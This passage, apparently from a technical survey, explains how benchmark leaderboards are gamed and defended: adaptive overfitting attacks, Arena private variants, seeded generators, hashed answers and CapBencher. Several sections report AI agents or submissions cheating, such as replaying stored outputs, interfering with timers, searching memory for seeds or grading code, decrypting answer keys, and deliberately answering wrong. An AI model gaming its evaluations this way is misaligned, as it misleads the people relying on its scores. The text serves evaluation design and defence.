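Blum and Hardt discarded the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, and proved that the gain still grows with √(k/n). In their simulation, the organiser used 4,000 of 12,000 items for the public leaderboard, and the attacker did not need to know which 4,000. Keeping the division secret therefore does not protect the public leaderboard from this attack, and the final ranking is safe only because nobody sees private scores until the end. Rounding does not help much either. The attack works if the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 items. Kaggle rounded to five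 decimal places, which would begin to hinder the attack only with more than ten billion items.

A serious entrant would start with better answers than coin tosses. Suppose it knows 8,000 of the 10,000 answers and guesses the other 2,000, for an accuracy of 90%. It can keep the 8,000 fixed and use its 400 submissions to vary the guesses. This raises its public score to about 92.8%, which could easily move it from the middle of a leaderboard to the top. Developers of language models can run a similar search by merging several models in different proportions and keeping the mixture that scores best on a hidden test.

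Long tests and limits on submissions slow the attack. Netflix's 2006 rules required a week between a team's submissions, while *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an article from Caltech, describes a limit of one a day. On a yes/no test as long as the quiz set, an attacker who submitted daily for five years would gain about one point.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives entrants a new score only when they have clearly improved. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and treats each submission as follows.

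1. It calculates the submission's score on the public items.
2. If this beats the entrant's previous best by more than the step, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

Under the Ladder, nearly all the answer sheets in the coin-tossing attack get the same score. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack by combining only the sheets that had raised the best score. Each success makes the next one less likely, so the number of successes grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of sheets. In their simulation, the Ladder's error was no larger than the gain the best of k random sheets would get by luck alone. For 400 sheets and 10,000 items, that gain is about 1.5 points, compared with an error of more than 6 points under ordinary scoring.

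They also proved that, whatever strategy an entrant uses, the displayed score differs from the true accuracy of the entrant's best submission by at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Under ordinary scoring, the difference can grow with √(k/n), which is far worse when k is large. They proved this bound by counting the possible histories of a competition. With a step of η, the displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, so an entrant can see relatively few different sequences of scores and react to them in relatively few ways. A large enough test is accurate for all the resulting submissions at once.

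The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 10,000 items, 400 submissions and the best choice of step size, the theorem only rules out errors above roughly 16 points, and the coin-tossing attack produces a smaller error than that even against ordinary scoring. The simulation is better evidence that the Ladder would help in a typical competition.

The organiser also has to choose a step small enough to show entrants real progress but large enough to stop them exploiting noise. Blum and Hardt's parameter-free version sets the step from the data. It compares each new submission with the previous best item by item and requires an improvement of at least one standard error, which is roughly a significance test at the 15% level. They describe this rule as mainly heuristic, because the usual test assumes that submissions do not depend on earlier scores.

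The paper tested this version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. It swapped a few places in the top ten, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder did no harm there but doesn't show that it prevents overfitting.

An entrant with several accounts can get around some of the protection, since each account has its own previous best. According to a calculation in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require about ten times as many items. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that nobody needs to know who owns which account.

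### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses the more general case of an analyst who repeatedly checks ideas against the same hidden data. Its method, Thresholdout, uses a training set that the analyst can see and a holdout set that only the algorithm can access. The analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm calculates it on both sets. If the two figures are close, the algorithm only confirms that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added.

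An analyst whose results hold up therefore learns almost nothing about the hidden items. When the results do not hold up, the noise protects those items. Dwork and colleagues set the amount of noise using differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect an algorithm's output. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n².

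They also analyse simpler feedback, such as a yes or no to whether a model's accuracy is above some level. There are at most 2^b possible histories of b bits of feedback, so if a model chosen in advance has a probability β of getting a badly misleading score, a model chosen after the feedback has a probability of at most 2^b × β. On 10,000 items, the chance that a score is off by more than three points is at most about 3 in 100 million for a model chosen in advance. After 20 yes/no answers the bound is about 3%, but after 25 it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. An exact score on 10,000 items can carry about 13 bits, so two exact scores are enough to make the bound useless. This is the worst case, and ordinary entrants distort scores far less, but it explains why both remedies withhold most of each score.

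An AI benchmark could use Thresholdout by publishing practice items drawn from the same source as the hidden ones. But a model that memorised the practice items would always score higher on them than on the hidden ones, so each query would count as overfitting and use up the allowance. Developers would have to keep the practice items out of training, or the evaluator would have to replace them.

### Why Kaggle entrants rarely overfit

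Roelofs and colleagues measured overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, by the gap between a submission's public and private scores. They found little or no sign of substantial overfitting, either across all submissions or among the top tenth. Any effect among the best submissions was usually below one percentage point of accuracy.

Most of the exceptions had flawed tests. One competition on decoding brain recordings had test data from only seven people, and the organisers divided it by person instead of at random, so the public and private items differed systematically. Another had only 400 public and 100 private items. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that differences between the public and private items may be a bigger problem than repeated use of a test, and they question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable.

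One explanation for the reassuring result is that entrants do not behave like attackers. Blum and Hardt point out that people who only check whether their latest submission clearly beats the last one are in effect applying the Ladder's rule themselves. Competing models also tend to be similar. In the photo competition, the best submissions mostly failed on the same items, so their scores rose and fell together, and choosing the highest score selected less for luck. Teams in that competition also made only about nine submissions each on average. On a yes/no test with the same number of public items (3,600), even a deliberate attack with nine submissions would gain only about 1.6 points.

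Kaggle's rules probably explain some of it as well. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit, so these competitions cannot show what would happen without limits. More importantly, a team gains nothing by inflating its public score, because the private items decide the prize. The findings are good evidence that honest tuning does little damage under those rules, but much weaker evidence about leaderboards where the public score decides who wins.

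### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023 and now called Arena, is that kind of leaderboard. It has no fixed items. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). On Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Because visitors constantly supply new prompts, there is no answer key to steal, but developers can still exploit score feedback.

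Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million votes and found that some developers tested many versions of a model under code names and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. They identified each variant's developer by asking the model who had made it, so the counts are approximate. The researchers disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

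Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice to see how far luck alone could separate two scores. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but picking the highest-scoring variant inflates the score because of this noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical variants would then score about 20 points too high on average.

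The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that also differed in true quality, but they report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's reply, objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. Arena's simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The 20-point estimate above is higher mainly because Cohere's test entries had wider margins of error.

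Arena also argues that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find a variant that really is better. This is reasonable when the developer releases that variant and Arena's voters want what other users want. Llama 4 did not clearly meet either condition. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

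### Unequal access to prompts

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the test prompts and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Cohere's share of the prompts it could have collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of votes on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the start-up Reka.

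Old prompts are useful because people ask similar things again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word the following month. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with another AI model judging the answers. The copy without Arena data won 23.5% of the time against a Llama model of similar size, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%.

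Arena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the result does not show a similar gain on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate very closely with Arena's, but a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that training for one test raises scores on the other equally. They also report that scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9% with the most Arena data, and take this as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. This is weak evidence, because a model could get better at answering people's questions in general without improving at multiple choice.

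Arena also disputes the share of votes involving open models, though the disagreement is mostly about definitions. Arena puts the share at 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributes to Singh and colleagues. Their figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to nearly 39%.

### Arena's later rules

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant permanently and to limit each company to a disclosed number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena has instead concentrated on collecting new votes to replace those that influenced the developer's choice of which variant to release. In May 2025, LMArena (2025), as the site then called itself, said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. It also promised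 a public list of retired models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has labelled any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes.

New votes correct the inflation if they replace the old ones, because nobody could have selected the model for its luck in votes not yet cast. If Arena pools old and new votes, the inflation shrinks more slowly. A model with 3,000 votes from before its release and 2,000 from afterward would keep about 60% of its original inflation.

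Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated 30 April, also requires a developer that wants a score at launch through early access to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Developers can still test as many variants as Arena has capacity for and receive the results privately. The policy does not require them to disclose how many they tested, so a visitor who sees a preliminary score cannot tell how many results it was selected from.

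## The Power Systems Agent Benchmark: a public generator with a private seed

Arena's visitors keep supplying new prompts, but a benchmark with right and wrong answers needs another source of new items, such as a program that generates them. The evaluator can publish the program and keep only its seed secret. The seed is the number that determines every random choice the program makes, so the evaluator can reproduce the same items by reusing it or generate new ones by changing it.

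*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) applies this idea to electrical engineering. The benchmark has 41 task families in eight areas, including short circuits, microgrids and power quality. An AI agent reads a file of structured data and returns a file of numbers or decisions. A grading program then recalculates the physics. A solution that breaks a hard limit, such as the permitted voltage range, scores zero. Other solutions score up to one, depending on how they compare with a reference solution. Any explanation the agent gives of its reasoning does not affect the score.

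### How a seed becomes a test

Each family has one public case. The benchmark stores no held-out cases, because the generator makes them when the evaluator needs them:

1. It takes the public case and redraws its numbers, such as network parameters, weather or electricity demand, using the private seed.
2. It runs a reference solver on the new case, which must find a solution.
3. It grades that solution, which must satisfy every hard limit.
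4. It makes small changes to the solution, none of which may score higher.
5. If the case fails any of these checks, it draws another. The seed determines the replacement too.

The fourth step matters because the benchmark scores agents relative to the reference solution. If that solution were poor, a mediocre answer could get full marks. The check covers only small changes, so a much better solution could still exist. When an agent beats the reference, the benchmark caps its score at one and flags the case.

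Trashchenkov tested the generator by drawing eight cases from each of its 41 families. All 328 cases passed the checks, and in 40 families all eight cases were different. In the other family, the agent has to locate a fault on a small network. There are few places to put the fault, so the eight draws gave only four different cases.

For public cases, Trashchenkov publishes each agent's solution, its grade and its log. For held-out cases, only the totals are public, because a correct solution gives away the answer, and the grading program's comments may too. Once the evaluator discloses a seed, anyone can regenerate all the cases from that round. This lets outsiders check the results, but the next round needs a new seed.

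### A short-circuit example

One family asks for the current that flows when all three phases of a supply short together. Engineers need this figure to choose circuit breakers that can interrupt it. The largest current, in kiloamperes, is

I = c × S / (√3 × V × Z)

where S is a reference power in megavolt-amperes (MVA), V is the voltage in kilovolts and Z is the impedance, or opposition to the current, as a fraction of a standard value. The factor c allows for a supply voltage above its nominal level.

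The benchmark's sample case uses 100 MVA, 10.5 kV and a voltage factor of 1.1. Suppose the public case has an impedance of 0.5. The current is then 1.1 × 100 / (1.732 × 10.5 × 0.5), or 12.10 kA. If the private seed changes the impedance to 0.4, the correct answer becomes 15.12 kA. A model that applies the formula passes both cases, but one that has memorised 12.10 fails the second, because its answer is 20% too low and the grading program accepts errors of only about 0.1%.

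The memorised answer is unlikely to pass by luck. In Trashchenkov's test of the generator, the standard deviation of the redrawn inputs was about 20% of their average. If the impedance followed a bell curve with that spread, centred on its public value, the memorised answer would pass on about one redraw in 250. The task also asks for the smallest current, which is calculated using a different voltage factor and the resistance of the fault itself.

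### The June 2026 scores

In June 2026 Trashchenkov gave three agents the public case from each family and one held-out case drawn from a new seed.

| Agent and model | Public mean score | Held-out mean score | Public cases within all limits | Held-out cases within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0.973 | 0.995 | 40 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 40 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
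| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.951 | 0.973 | 39 of 41 | 40 of 41 |

All three agents scored slightly higher on the held-out cases than on the public ones, whereas memorising the public cases would have made the public scores higher. This result is little evidence of how well the seed works, because the benchmark was new and models had had little chance to train on it. Trashchenkov makes the same point by calling the case for the generator "prospective".

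Most of the difference for Codex and Cursor comes from one task, scheduling power from electric-car batteries. All three agents failed the public case, which Trashchenkov attributes to a real gap in ability. But Codex and Cursor must have solved the redrawn version, since they stayed within the limits on every held-out case. Either the new numbers made the task easier or the agents were more careful the second time, and one attempt at each version is not enough to tell which.

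The held-out cases also exposed a mistake in the benchmark. In one fault-location case, all three agents correctly named the same section of the network, but the grading program required a different one. The program incorrectly modeled a current sensor just beyond the fault as detecting the fault current. The acceptance checks missed this because the reference solver used the same incorrect function, so its answers matched the grader's. Trashchenkov now treats any failure shared by every agent as a possible error in the test and inspects the case to find out.

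Outsiders could not have found this mistake in the published held-out results, which are only totals. But they can run the public generator with their own seeds and examine as many cases as they like. They could not do this with an ordinary held-out set, which only the evaluator can read.

### Replayed answers on GPU MODE's leaderboards

A private seed can also stop a program from reusing answers it computed earlier in the same test. GPU MODE, an online programming community, runs contests to write the fastest kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors (GPUs). The first two contests drew more than 25,000 submissions, according to *KernelBot*, a description of the contest platform.

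The contests are unusually open. The example in GPU MODE's *Creating a Python Leaderboard* puts the seeds for the test inputs in the public task file. According to *Submitting to Python Leaderboards*, also from GPU MODE, the platform runs each submission and a reference program on the same input and compares their outputs. Entrants can read the source code for the whole process.

*Fix Princeton cross-entropy replay exploit via phase-specific inputs* (Ammaar-Alam, 2026) describes a loophole in one of these tasks. The platform ran each submission in an untimed warm-up and then timed it on two halves of a calculation, separately and together. Only the combined time counted towards the ranking, but every phase used the same inputs. A submission could therefore calculate the correct outputs during the warm-up, store them, and return them in the ranked phase, passing the correctness check with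 an almost perfect time.

GPU MODE fixed this in April 2026 by drawing private seeds for each run. Each phase gets different inputs, as does each repetition within the ranked phase, so stored outputs are wrong. The reference program receives the same inputs as the submission, which keeps the speed comparison fair. The platform generates the inputs outside the timed part, so generating them doesn't distort the result.

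Changing the inputs would not have been enough if entrants had known the seeds, because a submission could have generated every input and calculated every output while loading, before the clock started.

Other tricks do not depend on the inputs. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe submissions that interfered with the timer or reported speeds the hardware could not physically reach. The researchers added fixed rules for known tricks, a check against physical limits and an AI judge that looks for new tricks. Across three contests, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of the next 40,998. Neither figure would include undetected hacks, so the true improvement could be smaller.

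### Keeping the seed out of reach

Hiding the seed from the tested program is hard when that program is a GPU kernel. PyGPUBench, a tool for timing GPU kernels, runs the submission in the same process as the benchmark because very short kernels are difficult to time from outside. The two share memory, so a submission written to cheat could search it for the seed or the expected outputs. PyGPUBench's developers wrote its main logic in compiled code to make this harder, but acknowledge that vulnerabilities remain.

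Evaluators can separate the two more completely when timing matters less. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tests whether agents can work out the password or serial number that a compiled program will accept. The agent works in a sealed container with no network. The container only queues the agent's answers, and a program outside it scores them. The private scoring data, including the usernames for which some answers must produce valid serial numbers, never enter the container.

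The Power Systems Agent Benchmark is less strict. It removes the answers and grading code from each task and runs the agent in a separate folder. Trashchenkov acknowledges that an agent could still search the rest of the computer for the grading program, and recommends containers for competitive use.

An agent can also recover a short seed from its own test questions. The generator is public, so an agent that sees one held-out case can try seeds until one reproduces it. The seeds in GPU MODE's documentation have only four to six digits. A private seed has to be as long and random as a salt, and the generator has to use all of it. A generator that shortens a 128-bit seed to 32 bits leaves only about four billion seeds to try.

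### Training on the generator

A developer who doesn't know the seed can still get around the secrecy by running the public generator with a million seeds of its own and training a model on the results. The earlier defence, secretly scoring a fifth of the items, failed against a developer who could tune to the whole pool. A generator makes the pool practically endless, so the developer cannot memorise every item, but the model can learn whatever the items have in common.

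The evaluator may want models to learn from practice cases. A model that has practised on a million short-circuit cases and learned the formula can calculate short-circuit currents, much as an engineering student learns from exercises. The Power Systems repository also includes the reference solvers. If a model reproduces one from memory and applies it correctly to new numbers, it has learned a method, not just an answer. But like any training on the test task, this practice would distort comparisons with models that had none.

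Training on the generator becomes gaming when the model learns something that is true only of the generator. About half the grading programs in the Power Systems Agent Benchmark calculate an engineering quantity exactly, while the others score decisions using simplified models, such as a linear estimate of how voltages respond in place of a full calculation. A model trained on endless draws could learn to exploit the errors in that estimate, and its solutions might break voltage limits on a real network. The fault-location mistake is a clearer case, because a model trained against the faulty grading program would have learned to name the wrong section and would have outscored the three agents that got the physics right.

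*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) has the same problem with its generator of logic puzzles hidden in stories. Eisner argues that nothing in the benchmark needs to stay secret because there is no fixed test to leak. But the generator builds its puzzles from six kinds of constraint and five story settings, and Eisner concedes that a company could train on it and overfit to these surface patterns.

How much a new seed protects therefore depends on what it changes. In CrackMeBench, the seed changes the passwords and constants in 12 generated programs. The easiest program stores its password as plain text, so the same simple search finds it even after the seed changes. Other programs calculate a serial number from a username, and remembering one correct serial number doesn't help because the agent has to write a script that works for usernames it has not seen.

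*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses seeds for more complicated items. It tests teams of agents on 851 software and data tasks, and holds back some seeds to refresh the leaderboard. A new seed changes the configuration values, field names and location of bugs in a task's files, but keeps the task's structure. This protects against memorised values, but a model that has learned from the public version which trap a task contains could look for the same trap in the held-out version. Kim and colleagues also adapted 650 of the tasks from bug reports in public software projects, so a model may have read about the underlying problem elsewhere.

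To tell learning from gaming, the evaluator has to test the model on something the generator does not produce. Suppose every short-circuit case had its impedances in series, so that a model could solve it by adding them up. The model would pass any number of new draws but fail on a network where the current divides between parallel paths. An evaluator could write a few such cases by hand, or check the agent's decisions in a full power-system simulator. Trashchenkov designed the benchmark so that a simulator could replace a simplified grading program without changing the task format. A more ambitious approach is to draw the types of task at random, as well as the numbers in them.

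### Unequal draws

Two seeds can produce tests of different difficulty. The seed mattered little for the one model Liang and colleagues checked, but the Power Systems round had only one held-out case per family. For an agent that solves 90% of cases, the standard error on 41 cases is about 4.7 percentage points. Eight cases per family would reduce it to about 1.7 points if the results were independent, though results within a family are probably somewhat correlated.

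Kim and colleagues tested 27 teams, each combining AI models in different roles, on 25 tasks with three seeds. The rank correlations between seeds were only 0.09 to 0.28, and the result changed from one seed to another for 28.9% of the pairs of team and task. The seeds don't account for all of this variation, because models can also give different answers to an identical task. Even so, a leaderboard based on one seed could easily have put the teams in a different order.

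Giving every system in a round the same draws, as GPU MODE does for a submission and its reference program, removes one source of unfairness, but it doesn't make scores from different rounds comparable. To compare them, an evaluator who changes the seed has to use many draws or rerun some of the old systems on the new test.

The acceptance checks in the Power Systems generator discard any draw that the reference solver cannot solve, which may remove some of the hardest cases. This makes the grading more reliable, but it also limits the test to problems that the benchmark's own methods can handle.

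### Comparing public with fresh seeds

A generator also lets evaluators detect leaks. They publish the cases from one set of seeds and keep the cases from another set private. After developers have trained new models on more recent web data, the evaluators test those models on both sets of cases. Both sets come from the same generator, so a model that does much better on the public cases has probably seen them. GSM1k allowed a similar comparison for GSM8K, but people had to write its problems by hand.

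*QEncodeBench* (Che, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for quantum programming. Models must turn a logic or arithmetic problem into a phase oracle, the part of a quantum search program that marks the correct solutions. The benchmark draws its main, harder and fresh tests from three separate groups of seeds. Without extended reasoning, accuracy was 10.0% on the frozen main test and 9.5% on 126 fresh problems. With extended reasoning, it was 45.4% on the main test and 52.4% on the fresh problems.

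Che and colleagues therefore found no sign that the models benefited from having seen the frozen problems. But the comparison could not have detected a small benefit, because the 95% margin of error on the fresh score of 52.4% is nearly nine points either way, before allowing for uncertainty in the frozen score.

Detecting small leaks takes many cases. Suppose a model's true accuracy is about 50% and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of finding a leak at the usual 5% significance level. The evaluator then needs roughly 100 cases in each set to detect a gain of 20 percentage points, 390 for 10 points and 1,570 for five. The generator makes the cases cheaply, but running an AI agent on thousands of them can be expensive.

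The evaluator should also measure the baseline difference between scores on the two sets before anything could have leaked, for example by testing some older models on both. In the reasoning results above, the frozen test was seven points harder, although that could be chance. If the difference were real, a later model with equal scores on both sets would seem unaffected by a leak, even though the leak had raised its frozen-test score by seven points.

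Comparing scores on the public and private seeds detects only leaked cases, even when the comparison is large and well calibrated. If a developer trained its model on the generator, scores would rise on both seeds and the difference between them would stay at zero.

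## Hashmarks and CapBencher: publishing a test without its true answers

Programs can generate endless short-circuit problems, but a program that generates good questions in virology or research mathematics is much harder to write. An evaluator who pays experts for such questions ends up with a fixed set that is expensive to replace. The evaluator can protect this set by publishing the questions and hiding the true answers, while still letting anyone calculate a score. Hashmarks does this by publishing only a hash of each answer. CapBencher publishes a readable answer key, but chooses each entry at random from several valid answers.

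### How a hashmark works

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to test language models for dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out bioterrorism or cyberwarfare. Regulators need such tests to judge a model's risk, but an ordinary benchmark on bioterrorism would include an answer key that terrorists could use. Requiring all testing to be private would avoid this, but Bricman feared that it would slow development and erode trust.

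A hashmark is a benchmark with hashed answers. Several experts and an auditor produce it together:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes every answer together with its question, and sends the auditor the questions and hashes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they can, hash their answers in the same way and send them back.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
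4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

A developer can then hash its model's answers and count the matches. Because identical answers to a question have identical hashes, the auditor can check that the experts agree without learning what they answered. Unlike with an ordinary held-out set, no single organisation holds the whole answer key.

The question serves as the salt, so an attacker has to start guessing again for each question, as with salted passwords. This salt is public, unlike the secret salts described so far, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Developers can therefore score their own models, but attackers can also test guesses.

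### Guessing the answers

The protection depends on how many plausible answers there are and how long it takes to test each one. Bricman recommends a slow hash, a function designed to take a lot of time and memory to compute. One such function, Argon2id, takes about a minute per hash on one core of a consumer processor with the suggested settings.

| Type of answer | Possible answers | Time to try all at one guess per second | Time at one guess per minute |
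|---|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| A name from a known list | 100,000 | 28 hours | 69 days |
| An answer with 40 bits of uncertainty | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years | 2.1 million years |

On average an attacker finds the answer halfway through the search, and can divide the work among many computers. Using 10,000 processor cores would cut the 35,000 years to three and a half. Slow hashing still makes a large difference, because an attacker who could test a trillion guesses a second against a fast hash would try all 2^40 possibilities in about a second. Honest users need only one hash per question, so scoring 1,000 answers at a minute each takes one core about 17 hours.

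A hashmark therefore cannot protect multiple-choice questions. It would also do little for school arithmetic, where the answer is often a whole number below 10,000. An attacker making one guess per second could find it within three hours. The answer must be hard to guess and have only one correct written form, because any variation in spelling changes the hash. Bricman suggests asking for a chemical's standard name, or for its structure in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as text. Proofs, explanations and computer programs are unsuitable because two correct ones rarely match exactly.

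Language models also make guessing easier. A model that usually gets a question wrong on its first try may still have the right answer among its 100 most likely guesses, and testing those takes only 100 minutes even at the slower rate. An answer with 40 bits of uncertainty for a blind search may have only a few bits for a good model, so hashmarks become weaker as models improve.

Bricman replies that a hashmark only has to make the search less attractive than other ways of finding the information, and that a model needing only a few guesses arguably had some of the knowledge already. These replies are reasonable if the aim is to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, but they are less reassuring about a benchmark's scores, because the developer can use the hash to confirm each correct guess and then train a model on the answer.

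Bricman also considered hiding which answers are right and revealing only how many are. An attacker could still work out the right answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the total, much as entrants extract information from the scores on a hidden leaderboard.

Encryption allows a wider range of answers than hashing. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, encrypts its answer files and decrypts them only in memory, where another language model can use them to grade a response. But unlike a hash, an encrypted answer can be decrypted with a key. The grading program needs that key, so a determined user may be able to find it and recover the answers, as an agent did with BrowseComp. QuArch also restricts access to its questions and keeps a private held-out set. Researchers must have their model tested on that set to appear on the leaderboard.

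Even when the answers are hashed, a developer could claim that its model failed a test of dangerous knowledge when it had passed, or the model could deliberately give wrong answers. Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, would one day let developers prove their scores. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues have since used such proofs in *P4Bench* to show that answers to two kinds of mathematical problem are correct.

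The readable questions can also draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman suggests adding many harmless questions so that attackers waste effort on them, but this makes the score less informative. If only a tenth of the questions concern serious dangers, a model could score 90% without answering any of the dangerous ones correctly.

### CapBencher's random key

Hashmarks gives no warning when a developer has obtained the answers. CapBencher, which its authors presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, publishes a key that can expose a model trained on it. Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026), in *CapBencher*, describe a procedure that a program can apply automatically to most standard benchmarks:

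1. Take a question with one true answer, such as an arithmetic problem whose answer is 15.
2. Add an instruction that makes L answers valid. For example, "add either 1 or −1, chosen at random" makes both 14 and 16 valid, so L is 2.
3. Draw one of the valid answers at random, say 16, and publish it as the key.
4. Score every model against this key, which never changes.

Solving the problem doesn't reveal whether the key is 14 or 16, so a model that solves it will match the key on about half of such items. The accuracy cap, which is the highest expected score for a model that hasn't seen the keys, is 1/L. The cap holds however a model chooses its answers. Even one that always adds 1 will match about half the keys, because the evaluator drew them independently of the model's choices.

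In a multiple-choice test, CapBencher treats the options as a circle and uses one of the true answer's two neighbours as the answer key. The question asks for a neighbour of the correct option, so if the true answer is B, the key is A or C.

Evaluators who don't mind revealing the true answers can publish them with a random ending added to each, chosen from L meaningless options. This version detects accidental leaks, because a model that has memorized the published file will reproduce the chosen endings more often than chance. A developer who cheats deliberately could remove the endings before training and avoid detection.

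When the evaluator publishes the key, anyone who opens the file can see the random choices. The alarm still works because an honestly developed model has not been trained on that file. An evaluator who scores submissions privately can keep the choices secret from developers as well.

### Recovering the original score

Suppose a model would answer a share s of the original questions correctly. If the answers are numbers, a wrong solution will rarely match the key by luck, so the expected capped score is about s/L. A model that would score 80% on the original GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, has an expected score of about 40% when L is 2.

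Lucky matches are common in a multiple-choice test with K options. If the model's mistakes fall evenly across the wrong options, its expected capped score is

s/L + (1 − s) × (1 − 1/L) / (K − 1)

The first term covers questions the model can answer, and the second covers mistakes that happen to match the keyed option. With four options and L = 2, this simplifies to 1/6 + s/3. A model that guesses blindly scores 25% on both versions, while a perfect model scores 50% on the capped one.

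Both formulas have the form a × s + b, where a and b depend only on L and K, and a is positive. Ishida and colleagues show that such a relationship holds under simple assumptions, so a better model also has a higher expected capped score. The evaluator can use (capped score − b)/a as an unbiased estimate of the original accuracy. For arithmetic problems with L = 2, this means doubling the capped score, which doesn't require the true answers. The estimate will be too low if a model solves problems but ignores the added instruction, since answering 15 in the example above is marked wrong.

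The drawback is extra noise. For a model at 80% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy rises from √(0.8 × 0.2/1,319), or 0.011, to 2 × √(0.4 × 0.6/1,319), or 0.027. This makes the capped test only about as precise as an ordinary test of 220 problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Ishida and colleagues report a rise from about 0.003 to 0.012. The proportional increase is larger because the estimate multiplies the noise by three instead of two.

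Ishida and colleagues argue that this noise is usually small compared with the gaps between successive generations of leading models, and they found that capping largely preserved the ranking. But it makes models with similar scores harder to tell apart. For two models near 80% on GSM8K, a gap of about 3 points would normally be statistically significant, but the capped version would require about 7.5.

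### When the alarm sounds

A score slightly above the cap could be luck, so CapBencher applies a one-sided binomial test. It asks how often a perfect but honest model would match at least as many keys as the tested model did. If the probability is below 5%, CapBencher flags the score. With L = 2, the thresholds are:

| Items in the benchmark | Correct answers that raise the alarm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
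| 100 | 59 | 59.0% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 50.8% |

An ordinary honest model is very unlikely to trigger a false alarm. A model with 80% accuracy would average 400 matches on 1,000 items, eight standard deviations below the threshold of 527. Only nearly perfect models run a real risk. An evaluator who expects to test many such models could use a 0.1% level instead, which raises the threshold on 1,000 items to 550.

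The method needs only the final score, so it works on commercial models whose internal calculations outsiders can't inspect. *Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?*, another ICML 2026 paper, applies the same principle to programming, using randomised tests that an honest agent can't expect to pass in full. It also proposes a training reward that discourages a model from improving its score beyond the cap.

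### Planted leaks and a merged model

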